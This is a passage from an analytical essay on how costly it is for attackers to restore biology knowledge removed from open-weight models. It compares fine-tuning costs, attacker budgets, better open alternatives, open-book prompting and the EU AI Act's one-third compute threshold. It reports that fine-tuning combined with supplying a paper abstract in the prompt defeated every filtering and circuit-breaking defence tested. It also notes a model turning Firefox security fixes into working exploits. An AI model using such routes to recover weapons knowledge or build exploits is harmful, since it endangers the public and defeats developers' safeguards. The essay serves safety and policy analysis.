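The cost of data widens the gap between suppression and removal. Attackers can sometimes restore suppressed knowledge with ordinary text, which is free, but a model that has lost the knowledge has to learn it from relevant material. If that material costs $50,000, the attack on the suppressed model in the example above still costs $500, but the attack on the model with complete removal now costs $60,000. The ratio falls from 0.05 when measured in compute to about 0.008 when measured in money.

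The attacker's budget also includes wages and the failed runs of an attack that works only some of the time. Wages and data are mostly fixed costs, so a defence that only adds training steps may hardly change the total. If an attacker spends $20,000 on data and wages and $100 on compute, a tenfold increase in the steps required raises the total from $20,100 to $21,000.

All of this applies only to the first successful attacker, because once someone uploads a restored model, everyone else can get the capability by downloading it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that some people share modified models specifically for harmful uses. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so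 developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

### Which attacker to plan for

How expensive recovery needs to be depends on who the attacker is. In an online exchange about defences against fine-tuning, a critic objected that researchers had tested one defence against a single pass over 10,000 examples, a tiny attack compared with pretraining. The critic argued that developers should expect an open-source community that wants to remove a model's safety training to have a budget of at least $1 million, and perhaps much more. For China or a large terrorist group, the critic's estimate was roughly 1 to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The critic saw no promising way to stop attackers with that much money, even with a defence that made the model hard to fine-tune for any purpose.

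For a $100 million run, 1 to 10% is $1 million to $10 million, so the two budgets overlap. For the $13 million model in the table, it is $130,000 to $1.3 million. Even $130,000 would buy 13 times the compute needed to teach the model one missing subject, so removing a subject can't delay such an attacker for long unless the data are very hard to get.

A community with a million dollars is a less convincing threat when the capability is knowledge of biological weapons. Far fewer people want help with a pathogen than want a chatbot that refuses fewer requests, and they would have trouble pooling money and working in the open. The more realistic attacker may be a small group with a few thousand dollars, for whom the data and wage costs in the previous estimates matter a great deal.

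A budget set as a percentage of the training run also covers more text over time. Training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For a model of a given size, 1% of the training run therefore covers about three times as much fine-tuning text as it did a year earlier.

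A researcher who works on these defences agreed that the attacks in the criticised tests had been very small, and that the defences would not stop a group that could afford to train its own model, but still thought it worthwhile to stop everyone with less money. Future models might also cost billions of dollars to train, and governments might be able to trace any training run of that size. A defence that made recovery nearly as expensive as training from scratch would then be valuable, because it would push attackers toward runs that governments could detect.

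This works for a defence that makes all fine-tuning expensive, if anyone can build one, but not for removing a single subject. In the example above, teaching the subject to a model that had never been trained on it cost less than 0.1% as much as the training run, so a system designed to detect billion-dollar runs would miss it.

### Other models an attacker could use

The comparison with learning from scratch helps researchers judge an unlearning method, but few attackers would ever consider learning from scratch. They want the capability, and will choose whichever source costs them least. The extra cost that a defence imposes is therefore

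min(recovery cost, cost of the best alternative),

provided that the unprotected model would have cost the attacker nothing.

Attackers can download models for free that are better at biology than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. On the 868 biology questions that can't be guessed from the options alone, the strictly filtered model scored 34.7% and the unfiltered one 43.2%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size from Meta, scored 64.6%, and Google's smaller Gemma-3 4B scored 52.4%. An attacker who fully restored the filtered model would end up with less biology than one who downloaded Llama, so the recovery cost of these particular models protects nobody. This is no criticism of the experiment, because O'Brien and colleagues built their models for research and didn't try to compete with commercial ones.

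Recovery cost matters most when the protected model is much better than any unprotected model an attacker can get, as could happen if someone stole the weights of a leading closed model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its general index of capabilities, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the open models have no comparable safeguards, removing a capability from the closed model would deny it to the thief for about four months, until an open model offered something similar.

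The true delay may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the delay by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may arise because the outside companies that run open models for private tests run them poorly. The delay also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open model. None of these figures is specific to biological weapons.

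A developer who releases the best open-weight model has to compare it with the second-best open model instead. If that model is only slightly weaker and its developer removed nothing, removing a capability from the best model achieves little until other developers do the same.

A capability that is already available can also be cheap to use. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Someone who wants such attacks has no reason to spend $10,000 restoring computer security knowledge in another model.

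### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker can also supply the missing facts without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the forget set. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. Each question was meant to be hard for non-experts but answerable by experts, or by anyone with the abstract in front of them. The researchers asked each question "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

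With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand text about them. Models with circuit breaking resisted even with the answer in the prompt, because that defence disrupts how a model processes text on the subject. But no model, including those that combined filtering with circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract. O'Brien notes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that fine-tuning alone had left the filtered models well below the unfiltered one.

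The open-book route needs almost no compute. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 6.9-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10¹² FLOP to read a 300-token abstract. The fine-tuning attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to read three million such abstracts.

An attacker still has to find the right document, though, whereas the test supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. That seems right for single facts. Their argument is less reassuring for tasks that require understanding and combining many papers, since a capable filtered model might do that well. The open-book test doesn't measure this ability, because one abstract always contained the answer.

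The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give only trusted users a database of dual-use biology for the filtered model to read.

### A legal threshold of one third

EU rules on AI already use the ratio of the compute for modifying a model to the compute for training it. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. As an indicative criterion, the European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025) treat someone who modifies another company's model as a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

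Someone who can't find out or estimate that compute instead uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The European Commission prefers a relative threshold because it wants to treat models of different sizes equally, and training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. Its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

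Measured recoveries have taken far less than a third of the original training. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, restoring the biology capability took about 0.7% of the original training tokens for the RMU model and 5% for the strictly filtered one. An attacker could therefore restore a removed capability without coming close to the threshold.

The threshold is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Restoring knowledge of biological weapons could cause such a change with a tiny fraction of the compute. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission might still treat the attacker as a provider, but the resulting documentation duties would do little to deter someone building a weapon.

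Under the guidelines, the original developer of a model with high-impact capabilities can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to mitigations, which would presumably include unlearning. The Commission holds that such a model still poses systemic risks, but the developer can count the mitigations toward its duty to reduce those risks.
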